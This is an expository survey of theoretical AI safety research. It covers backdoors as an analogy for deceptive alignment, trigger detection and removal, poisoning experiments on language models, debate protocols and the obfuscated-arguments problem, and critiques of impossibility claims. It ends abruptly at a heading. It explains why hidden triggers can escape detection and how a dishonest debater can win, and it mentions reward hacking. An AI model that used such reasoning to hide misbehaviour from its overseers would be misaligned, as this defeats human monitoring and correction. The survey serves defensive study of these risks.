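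Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies deceptive alignment by comparing it to a backdoor, a change that alters a model's behaviour only on rare inputs called triggers. The comparison turns a vague worry into a question that mathematicians can answer. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the original model represents one that cooperates on every input, the altered model represents the deceptive one, and the trigger represents any input that reveals that training is over.

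The analogy between backdoors and deceptive behaviour also has a flaw, which ARC acknowledges. A backdoor has a designer who can work hard to hide it, but deceptive behaviour would come out of ordinary training, which has no such designer. So even if an attacker can hide a backdoor from every feasible defence, training may never produce behaviour that is hidden as well. Proofs that defence succeeds are also hard to apply. They have to restrict the attacker, because an unrestricted attacker always wins, and training may not satisfy the restriction.

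### The game

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in one type of model so that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the defender the easier task of deciding whether a particular input is the trigger, rather than whether the model contains a backdoor. A developer who could detect triggers while the model was in use could block the input or override the model's answer.

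The functions in the game take a string of $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. Both players know the family $\mathcal F$ that the functions come from, and the attacker also knows the defender's strategy.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses an altered function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:
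$$f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*),\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}[\,f^*(x)\neq f(x)\,]\leq\varepsilon.$$
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can run it on random inputs from $D$, and must say which case it is.

Here $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of inputs, no longer the size of a perturbation. The defender never sees both functions, and can win half the time by guessing. If the attacker cannot find a suitable $f^*$, the defender wins that case automatically.

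The trigger has to be random because otherwise nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one. An attacker could take any two functions that almost always agree, pick an input on which they differ as the trigger, and call either function the original.

The family of functions that output 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all others has a VC dimension of only 1. If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, they could choose the $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random string. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function with its single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was. In effect, the attacker would have removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting one.

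In the actual game, the attacker must commit to $f$ first. The trigger is then almost certainly a string on which $f$ outputs 0, so $f^*$ has to output 1 on it. The defender wins almost every time by raising the alarm whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input.

### Defence with unlimited computing time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and the VC dimension $v$ of the family. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable chance of winning is

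$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(v\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender's chance of winning therefore approaches certainty exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $1/v$.

The defender wins by predicting what the original function would have answered. It labels a batch of random inputs with the function it has received, uses this labelled batch to predict the label of the given input, and compares the prediction with the function's own answer. If the function is $f$, the two should agree. If it is $f^*$, the batch probably contains no input on which $f^*$ differs from $f$, so the labels are the ones $f$ would have given. The defender is then predicting $f(x^*)$, and $f^*$ gives the opposite answer.

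The defender can make the prediction with a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given $m-1$ examples, its error rate is at most $v/m$. Larger batches give better predictions but are more likely to include an input on which the functions differ. Christiano and colleagues set $m$ to about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, which limits that risk to one batch in five. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh batches and takes a majority vote.

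Suppose $v$ is 10 and the functions may differ on one input in 100,000. Each batch then has 20,000 inputs, and a prediction from correct labels is wrong at most 0.05% of the time. With 2,000 batches, almost certainly fewer than a quarter contain a misleading label. The vote can then go wrong only if the prediction method fails on another quarter of the batches, which has a probability of at most 0.2%. The defender therefore wins at least 99.8% of games.

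Christiano and colleagues proved that no defender can do much better. Their proof uses a set of $v$ inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The attacker gives $v-1$ of them a probability of $\varepsilon$ each, labels these at random, and flips the label of whichever one becomes the trigger. Random labels with one flipped still look like random labels. If $\varepsilon$ is again one in 100,000 but $v$ is 100,001, these inputs make up the whole distribution, and the defender can only guess.

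ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension, $v$, is similar to its number of weights. With a VC dimension of a billion, the proof guarantees a 99% chance of winning only if the functions differ on fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. ARC thinks it reasonable to assume that $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/v$ for deceptive models. If a model has about as many training examples as weights and misbehaves much more often than once in $v$ inputs, the misbehaviour will show up repeatedly in training, and training will remove it.

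This argument doesn't cover every case, because of the constant factors. A model that misbehaves on one input in ten billion would probably never do so during a billion training examples, but that rate is still too high for the proof to guarantee that the defender can do better than guessing.

### Defence with limited computing time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore defined efficient defence, in which the defender must run in polynomial time and $\varepsilon$ must be below the inverse of some polynomial. They proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a family, an efficient defender can defend it. The defender uses the same vote, but makes each prediction with the efficient learning algorithm. As Servedio explains, a learning algorithm counts as efficient only if the classifiers it produces also run quickly, so the defender can apply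 them quickly to the given input.

The converse is false, because some families are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. One example is a family of $2^n$ functions whose outputs are all chosen by independent coin tosses. Any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no $f^*$ to choose, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function, because its values on new inputs are unrelated to the values already seen.

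In a less trivial version, the family also includes copies of these functions with the answer to one input changed. The attacker can now insert a backdoor, but the defender can read the function's description and check whether it changes the answer to the given input. Both examples are artificial because they need either exponentially large tables or a shared source of random answers that every program can query. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would give a compact example.

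Efficient defence is impossible for general programs under cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues proved this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. They showed that an attacker can choose two polynomial-size circuits that differ only on the trigger, and that no polynomial-time defender will do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled in a strong sense without changing what they compute.

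A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because the VC dimension of such circuits is only polynomial and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-n}$. Detecting bad behaviour, like training good behaviour, can therefore be possible in principle but computationally hard. For language models, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that external filters cannot in general guarantee safety.

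### A defence that is faster than learning

Decision trees are a natural family for which defence takes much less computation than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and each bit determines which one it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many different bits the tree reads on the given input, and flag the input if there are too many.

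Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender raises the alarm at 17 bits. A random input reaches any given leaf at that depth with probability $2^{-17}$, or one in 131,072. Together, the leaves at that depth or deeper therefore receive less than 1% of inputs, so false alarms are rare.

Now suppose the attacker may change the answer on fewer than one input in ten billion. For more than 99% of triggers, the original tree reads at most 16 bits. Let the altered tree read $k$ bits of the trigger. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit read by either tree reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. The trees therefore disagree on that input too. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(16+k)}$ of the total. This share is below one in ten billion only if $16+k$ is at least 34, so $k$ is at least 18 and the defender raises the alarm.

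The check takes about as long as running the tree once, and it needs no examples. Known learning algorithms are much slower. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) describes one by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler that works for every distribution of inputs and takes $n^{O(\log s)}$ steps for trees with $n$ input bits and $s$ leaves. With 100 input bits and 1,000 leaves, that is about $10^{20}$ steps if we ignore the constant in the exponent. For uniformly random inputs, polynomial-time methods exist if the learner can query the label of any input, but they still evaluate the tree many times.

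Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function arrives at its answer instead of running it on other inputs. They hope that similar defences exist for other families, but a simple version fails for logical formulas. Consider a formula that outputs 1 when its last two bits are both 1, and a backdoored version that also outputs 1 when the first $n-1$ bits are all 1. The obvious way to write the backdoored version includes a part that checks for this second condition, which would be easy to notice because it is active on only one random input in $2^{n-1}$.

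Thomas Read found an equivalent formula without any such part. On random inputs, each of its logical operations receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A defender looking for unusual activity would notice nothing when the trigger arrived, and might have to rewrite the formula to expose the backdoor.

### Which defences could work against a deceptive model

Christiano and colleagues doubt that the voting defence would work against deceptive alignment. The defence succeeds in the game because a random trigger is unlikely to appear in the batches used for prediction, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. The defence also trains new models on the original model's answers, and if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, similar training might do so again.

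ARC also analysed a defence that looks for a more typical function close to the one received. The defender draws a random function from the family and flags the given input if the two functions differ on it. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially as its disagreement with the received function grows. In theory, this does almost as well as the voting defence. A developer might approximate it by making small random changes to a network's weights, which would avoid training from scratch. But ARC warns that many methods that favour typical or simple functions may also favour deceptive ones, because a general strategy of pursuing goals could be simpler than a collection of specific good habits.

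Christiano and colleagues consider mechanistic defences more promising. If a defender could identify the part of a model that detects that it is no longer in training, activity in that part would be a warning however the trigger arose. So far, though, there are few examples of such defences, and a decision tree is much easier to read than a neural network.

Christiano and colleagues also left open whether any natural family is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Decision trees don't settle this, since nobody has proved them hard to learn from random examples. Shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of $n$, are one candidate. They are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption, but nobody knows whether they are efficiently defendable. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists finding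 such a family as a central challenge.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to defend against it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to replace a model's answer with one that is nearly the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of $n$ numbers, and the model is accurate on most inputs but may give any answer on an input $x^*$ chosen by the attacker. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, each on its own uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so the model is very likely to be accurate at both. Because the correct function is nearly linear, the defender can extend the line through these two answers to estimate the answer at $x^*$. Repeating this and taking the median of the estimates removes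 the effect of an occasional bad point.

The number of times the defender must run the model does not depend on $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch takes on the order of $n$ examples. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 numbers per input, the model's error on most inputs has to be 2,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept at $x^*$. Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

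Their assumptions differ from those of Christiano and colleagues in several ways:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the dangerous input | Chance | The attacker |
| Who chooses the correct labels | The attacker | Nature |
| What the defender can use | The model's full description | The model's answers, and sometimes correctly labelled examples |
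| What the defender must do | Recognise the trigger | Give an answer that the backdoor barely affects |

Goldwasser and colleagues thus avoid assuming that the trigger is random, which is the assumption that fits deceptive alignment worst. But the defender has to know that the correct answers follow a simple pattern of a known kind. Nobody knows such a pattern for the tasks people give to language models, such as writing software or offering advice.

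Detection and removal can also differ in difficulty. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied attacks on models in use and showed that, for classification, a defender can neutralise attacks if and only if it can detect them. They also showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, there is a generative task for which a defender can neutralise attacks that it cannot detect.

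### Do trained networks resemble the hard circuits?

Trained networks do not closely resemble any of the families that theorists can defend. They are much more complicated than linear functions or small decision trees, and their inputs are far from uniformly random. They do not obviously resemble the hard circuits either, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction.

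*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more precise reason to doubt that training produces such circuits. Suppose an attacker wants a model to learn a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, but can only add labelled examples to the training data. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it. The argument does not apply to the hard circuits, because their attacker writes the function directly.

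Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers and 10,000 other lists, the models applied this rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders with the same amount of labelled data recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy.

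A harder rule used the remainder when a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers is divided by 1,024. Attackers and defenders both did no better than chance on new lists, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. Gradient descent fails on this rule for much the same reason it fails on parity. The experiment therefore shows what ordinary training can install, but does not test every efficient algorithm.

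These results are encouraging for defending against deliberate attacks through training data, but much less so for detecting deceptive alignment. Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and a developer who suspects deception may have none. In another experiment, the defender first had to search the altered model for likely triggers. This worked well when a trigger was an input containing one or two secret phrases. When the input had to contain ten, most runs failed to recover the rule accurately with up to 10,000 examples. A deceptive model might also use general knowledge to recognise the end of training, without having seen examples labelled for that purpose.

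There is also some evidence that cryptographic hardness can occur in ordinary networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved under standard assumptions that a natural component of some networks has this hardness without being designed to.

A network could also be hard to inspect without being cryptographically hard. Researchers understand little of how large networks compute their answers, and ARC regards this as an informal kind of obfuscation that could hide a deceptive mechanism. Most encryption needs large circuits, so the institute's agenda includes the question of whether hardness results would still hold for a model that is a small circuit connecting parts nobody fully understands. If they did not, a defender might only need to understand how the parts connect.

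Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the whole training process. In the hard-circuit construction, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC therefore proposes a version of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, to represent a developer with a full record of training. It also suggests limiting the attacker's computing power, or letting the attacker choose any trigger that passes a test too slow for the defender to run.

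## Proofs about training for honest answers and human preferences

A model with no hidden trigger can still learn to give false answers. If people grade its answers during training, it receives reward for the answers they believe. On questions they cannot check, a convincing false answer receives as much reward as a true one, so training does not favor an honest model even where one exists.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. One AI system answers a question, another disputes the answer, a human judge decides which system argued better, and training rewards the winner. The judge does not have to be able to answer the question alone, as long as the dispute narrows to a point that the judge can settle.

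In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one system writes a long piece of code, and its opponent claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The two systems trace the function until they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard questions in this way, but the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

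### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose the question is whether a 2,048-bit number $x$ is prime, and $x$ is the product of two secret primes of similar size. Both debaters know that $x$ is not prime, because the Miller-Rabin test shows this quickly without finding a factor. The dishonest debater says that $x$ is prime anyway, divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt x$ into ten ranges, and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater can identify it only by knowing roughly where the factor lies.

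In each round, the honest debater challenges one range, and its opponent divides that range into ten smaller ones. After about 308 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it divides $x$. An honest debater that guesses in every round reaches the factor about once in $10^{308}$ debates. Choosing the right range every time would amount to factoring $x$, which is infeasible as far as anyone knows.

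The judge cannot simply distrust arguments of this form, because every step would be true if $x$ were prime. Here the honest debater could ask the judge to run the Miller-Rabin test, but a model may know the answers to other questions without having a short proof. After a project in which people took part in many debates, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in that project.

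An honest model for the primality question is easy to build, since it only has to run the test and report the result, but debate rewards the dishonest model. An earlier protocol avoids this by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, the debaters must explain every part of the code in advance, which removes the main advantage of debate.

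### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, one model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. After the prover has given its answer and the estimator has said how likely a "yes" is, each round proceeds as follows.

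1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

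With rounds numbered down from $d$ to 0, the prover's reward in round $k$ is

$$\frac{a\,(m-\hat p)}{\rho^{k}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and $m$ is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if not. The prover's statement $a$ about $\hat p$ is $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, $m$ comes from human judgement. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small initial reward, $1/\rho^{d+1}$, if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

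In the primality example, exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can consistently give "x is prime" a probability of 0 and each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If neither model has any idea where the factor is, the range the prover chooses really does have a 90% chance of being free of factors. The prover can't expect to gain by calling the estimate too high or too low, so it gains nothing on average from the dishonest argument.

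But the estimator could give the same probabilities when $x$ is prime. An honest prover would then expose only a tiny error in the estimator's last probability. To reward honest provers noticeably, the protocol needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend on every subclaim. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however the errors are related.

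Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and 80 of 120 do. Someone would have to overturn 20 of the 80 to change the conclusion. If they choose the 20 at random, each of the 80 has a 25% chance of being overturned, so a 25% error rate per study can change the conclusion every time. The argument is therefore stable with $\rho=4$. In the primality argument, a single false subclaim can change the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 10, the number of subclaims. The chance of at least one error among $q$ subclaims is at most $q\varepsilon$, so every argument is stable to some degree, with $\rho$ no higher than $q$.

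The main theorem has two parts. If an honest prover can answer every question that arises, and its argument is $\rho$-stable, its expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. And for every prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average reward below

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is as small as we like, though a smaller $\eta$ requires a larger estimator. A prover that is right 80% of the time therefore earns at most about 80% of what an honest one can. This limit holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol may reject a true claim that has no stable argument, but it doesn't reward false ones.

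A second theorem concerns training. If the estimator always responds nearly optimally to the prover, and the prover chooses its strategy anticipating this, then the prover answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\rho=2$, $q=10$ and five levels of subclaims, this guarantees more than 95% accuracy, provided that the prover lacks the necessary knowledge on at most one question in 6,400 and a stable argument on at most one in 6,400.

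The estimator's size is at most on the order of $q\,2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the length of the question. For the values above, ignoring constants, this bound is about $10^{19}n$, although the complete argument has only 100,000 steps. The theory guarantees a saving over checking every step only for far longer arguments.

### An estimator that exists but may be impossible to find

The second half of the main theorem guarantees that a suitable estimator exists but gives no feasible way to train one. The proof builds the estimator by repeated correction, starting with one that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever a simple test based on the prover's behaviour can distinguish the estimates from the truth, the proof shifts the estimates to defeat that test. After at most on the order of $2^q/\delta^2$ corrections, no such test has an advantage above $\delta$. Each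 correction adds only a small piece to the estimator, so the finished estimator is small and quick to run.

However, the procedure needs the true answers to the subclaims to make each correction, and these can take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run the procedure. This resembles World 4, in which a good classifier exists but training takes too long to find it. Here, though, nobody has proved that every other way of finding the estimator would also take too long.

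The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks the exponential-time step is probably necessary and asks for a proof or a counterexample. The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released in July 2026 contains neither. It corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability using conditional probabilities, but the corrected proof still uses the exponential-time procedure.

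The primality example gives no reason to think the step is necessary. Anyone can multiply two random primes to produce a question for which they know the true answer to every subclaim about ranges. With enough such questions, one could estimate the averages that the corrections require. AISI also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version would work, and having a supply of questions with known answers might be one. But debate is meant for questions such as whether a complicated research plan is safe, and no such supply exists for those.

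This gap affects how much developers can learn from a training run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average reward to judge whether training has succeeded. That works if the estimator is close to the best possible response, but if training fails to find a good estimator, a dishonest prover could also earn a high reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, which should help if gradient descent can find good estimators.

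The theorem also gives no guarantee when the prover doesn't know the answer. AISI suggests that honesty, meaning that the model gives its best guess, might be easier to guarantee than correctness. It tentatively defines a model as honest if no small program built from the model can do much better than chance at telling its correct runs from its incorrect ones. Other researchers try to train models to abstain when they don't know the answer.

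### The cost of agreement

Many questions about how an AI system should behave have no single correct answer, because people disagree about what they want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication it takes to resolve such disagreements. In its model, $N$ people and AI systems discuss $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible situations. The participants start with different beliefs about which situation they are in and exchange messages. They reach agreement when, with high probability, any two participants' expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every objective.

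Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement must exchange on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if the participants reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable. But the bound itself is modest. It grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and Nayebi's own illustration has five. With 100 participants and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five objectives require about 330,000 bits, or 42 kilobytes, up to a constant factor. The cost becomes exponential only if the number of objectives does, for example if there are as many objectives as possible situations.

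A stronger bound adds a term proportional to $D$. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, $D$ is about $10^{30}$, and agreement is infeasible even for two participants whose beliefs differ noticeably. This bound applies when the participants first reconcile their beliefs about all the situations in a particular way, and each bit of a message changes the odds by only a limited factor. It does not cover methods that exploit patterns, for example by treating a million similar situations alike.

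Agreement is always possible in this model. Nayebi gives a method that reaches it with at most on the order of $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. So the theorems concern how much communication agreement takes, and they don't show that human values are irreconcilable.

In Nayebi's analysis, two participants with limited computing power who start from the same beliefs might need more than $10^{10^{13}}$ calls to basic procedures to agree on one objective to within 0.5. This figure is an upper bound for one method, which also requires the participants to imitate perfect reasoners closely, so it does not show that every method is slow.

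A lower bound also applies to methods of this kind, which rely on random samples. If two participants' beliefs differ only by a tiny amount $\nu$, they need at least on the order of $1/\nu$ samples, and in Nayebi's example $\nu$ is about $e^{-D}$. But two participants with the same information and such similar beliefs already have almost identical expected scores, so for practical purposes they agree from the start. Nayebi infers that "reward hacking", in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend, is inevitable when there are many possible situations. The result shows that random samples miss rare situations. But it involves no model trained on a reward, so it doesn't establish that training would find and exploit the situations the samples missed.

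Nayebi is cautiously optimistic that agreement is feasible if people choose a small set of objectives, exploit the structure of the task, and concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous. The model leaves out the possibility that participants agree on something false or harmful. It also assumes that they report their expectations honestly, which is what debate is meant to achieve.

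### A claimed trilemma

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a helper model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores the main model's answers during training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim, in *Position*, that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent the full range of human values, withstand attacks and changes in its environment, and remain feasible to train. They state that the first two goals together require at least on the order of $2^{d}$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context.

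Their abstract says they prove this, but the paper contains no proof. It gives three definitions, an "informal" statement of the trilemma and a list of bounds without derivations. The limitations section describes the arguments as sketches that rely on worst-case reasoning.

The definitions don't support the claim either. A model counts as representative if the training procedure's estimate of its average value to people is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average. For a single model whose value to each person lies between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,000 people gives an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. But Sahoo and colleagues say that global representation takes 10 million to 100 million samples. A model that serves the majority well and ignores everyone else can also meet this definition, although the paper's main concern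 is that RLHF erases minority views.

Robustness has a similar problem. The formal definition requires acceptable performance with probability $1-\delta$ over a random disturbance. With $\delta=0.001$, about 3,000 random tests without a failure would confirm this with 95% confidence. The paper nevertheless treats the definition as covering the worst disturbance, and points out that finding the worst one is NP-hard in general. Finding the worst perturbation of an image is also NP-hard in general, yet adversarial training still achieves partial robustness to such perturbations.

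A requirement of $2^d$ would be plausible if people's preferences in each context were unrelated to their preferences in any other. No compact model could then store them, much as no short program computes Prach and Lampert's arbitrary functions. But real preferences have a great deal of structure. Sahoo and colleagues also don't distinguish unrelated preferences from conflicting ones. If people's demands are incompatible, no model can satisfy all of them, even with unlimited computing power.

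The practical concern behind the paper, biased preference data, doesn't depend on the trilemma. Sahoo and colleagues report that developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from people with similar backgrounds. A larger sample of similar people would have the same bias, but recruiting a wider range of people is not a computationally hard problem.

### Claims that safe AI is impossible

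*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that making highly capable AI safe through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao claims there is a paradox, because people use machine learning when they cannot list all the rules for a task, yet teaching a model to be safe would require examples that cover all the rules. Yao overlooks generalisation. By the counting argument for ordinary learning, a modest sample can identify a good classifier even though it covers a negligible share of all inputs. Yao's argument would also rule out learning to recognise handwritten digits.

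Yao counts a neural network as safe if its safety margin, the distance from any input to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, is at least $\varepsilon$. The most important of Yao's theorems states that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, so random weights would have no chance of being safe, just as a random point on a line has no chance of being exactly 0.5.

The proof fails at its central step, which is to show that safe policies have measure zero. As Yao notes, the margin changes continuously with the weights. If a network has a margin of 0.2 and safety requires 0.1, every sufficiently small change to the weights leaves the margin above 0.1, so the safe networks around it fill a positive volume. Yao moves the weights far enough to make the network unsafe, but doesn't show that an arbitrarily small move would do so. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000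 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas we would expect none if safe policies had measure zero.

Another theorem is supposed to extend such results from perfect safety to safety with a small error rate. Its proof wrongly treats the policies that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one. The strict set is the subset, since every policy with an error rate below 1% also has one below 5%. The theorem's conclusion is also false. If the error rate changes continuously, as Yao assumes, any perfectly safe network has neighbours with very small error rates, and these neighbours fill a positive volume unless the network lies in some unusual corner of the space.

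Yao also claims that training would almost never reach a safe network. The proof assumes that the safe networks form an extremely thin set and that training paths avoid thin sets, so most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. The second assumption is reasonable for a path chosen independently of the safe set, but the path of gradient descent depends on the loss. For example, when gradient descent trains a linear classifier, it provably approaches the single direction with the largest margin, which a random path in high dimension would almost never come near.

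Yao's result about verification is sounder. For any logical formula with $m$ variables, one can build a policy that is unsafe on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. Checking that the policy is perfectly safe then means checking that the formula is always true, a coNP-complete problem that is believed to have no efficient solution. The proof also covers nonzero error rates, but only below $2^{-m}$. Yao says society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion. At that tolerance, the proof applies only to formulas with at most 29 variables, and a computer can check all of the inputs to such a formula because there are at most 537 million.

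For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. That takes a lot of computation, but not an exponential amount. It gives no protection, however, against an adversary who knows a rare trigger. Yao uses a policy controlled by a secret key to try to show that such triggers would survive any safety training that preserves a model's capability. But that policy behaves catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time. The proofs about planted backdoors are much stronger because the triggers for those backdoors are rare.

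Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system, or someone attacking it, may search for inputs on which safety fails. This is a good reason to consider the worst input but not the worst policy, and the verification theorem depends on policies that encode arbitrary logical formulas. Developers can favour networks that are easier to verify, as they already do when they train image classifiers with interval bounds.

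## Experiments on what better training signals can fix

Developers can also change what a model learns from. The difficulty of learning a rule depends on the information the learner receives, so a rule that is too hard to learn from one kind of training data can be easy to learn from another. For example, a cryptographic task becomes easy for anyone who holds its trapdoor. On clustered data, finer labels led gradient descent to a robust network that it otherwise did not find. A richer training signal might therefore help when a safety property is hard to train, provided that someone can supply it.

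### A parity in seven small steps

Gradient descent does not learn large parities from labels alone. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that a neural network can learn them efficiently if each training example also includes the intermediate steps of the calculation.

Suppose the strings have 16 bits and the secret positions are 1, 4, 5, 7, 10, 11, 13 and 16. If we write each 1 as $-1$ and each 0 as $+1$, the parity is the product of the eight secret bits. We can compute it by multiplying those bits in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. Take a string whose secret bits are 1 only at positions 4, 5, 7 and 13.

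| Step | Values multiplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions 1 and 4 | $-1$ |
| 2 | Positions 5 and 7 | $+1$ |
| 3 | Positions 10 and 11 | $+1$ |
| 4 | Positions 13 and 16 | $-1$ |
| 5 | Results of steps 1 and 2 | $-1$ |
| 6 | Results of steps 3 and 4 | $-1$ |
| 7 | Results of steps 5 and 6 | $+1$ |

Ordinary training data show only the result of step 7. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16. Every wrong choice agrees with the label on exactly half of all strings, even if seven of its eight positions are right, so a learner gets no sign that it is nearly correct.

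When the data also includes the other six results, the learner can work out the steps one at a time. The result of step 1 always equals the product of bits 1 and 4, while each of the other 119 pairs matches it only half the time. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong pair still fits is about one in 9,000. Step 5 combines two of the 20 values the learner has by then, so there are 190 pairs to check. All seven steps require checking 1,211 pairs in total. For 64 bits with 32 secret positions, the learner checks about 97,000 pairs instead of $1.8\times10^{18}$ sets of positions.

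The intermediate results also make noisy parity easy. If noise flips every result independently with probability 10%, the right pair matches the result of step 1 on 90% of examples. Step 5 involves three noisy values, so the right pair matches about 76% of the time. A few hundred examples are enough to distinguish either rate from the 50% expected by chance.

### Training with and without the steps

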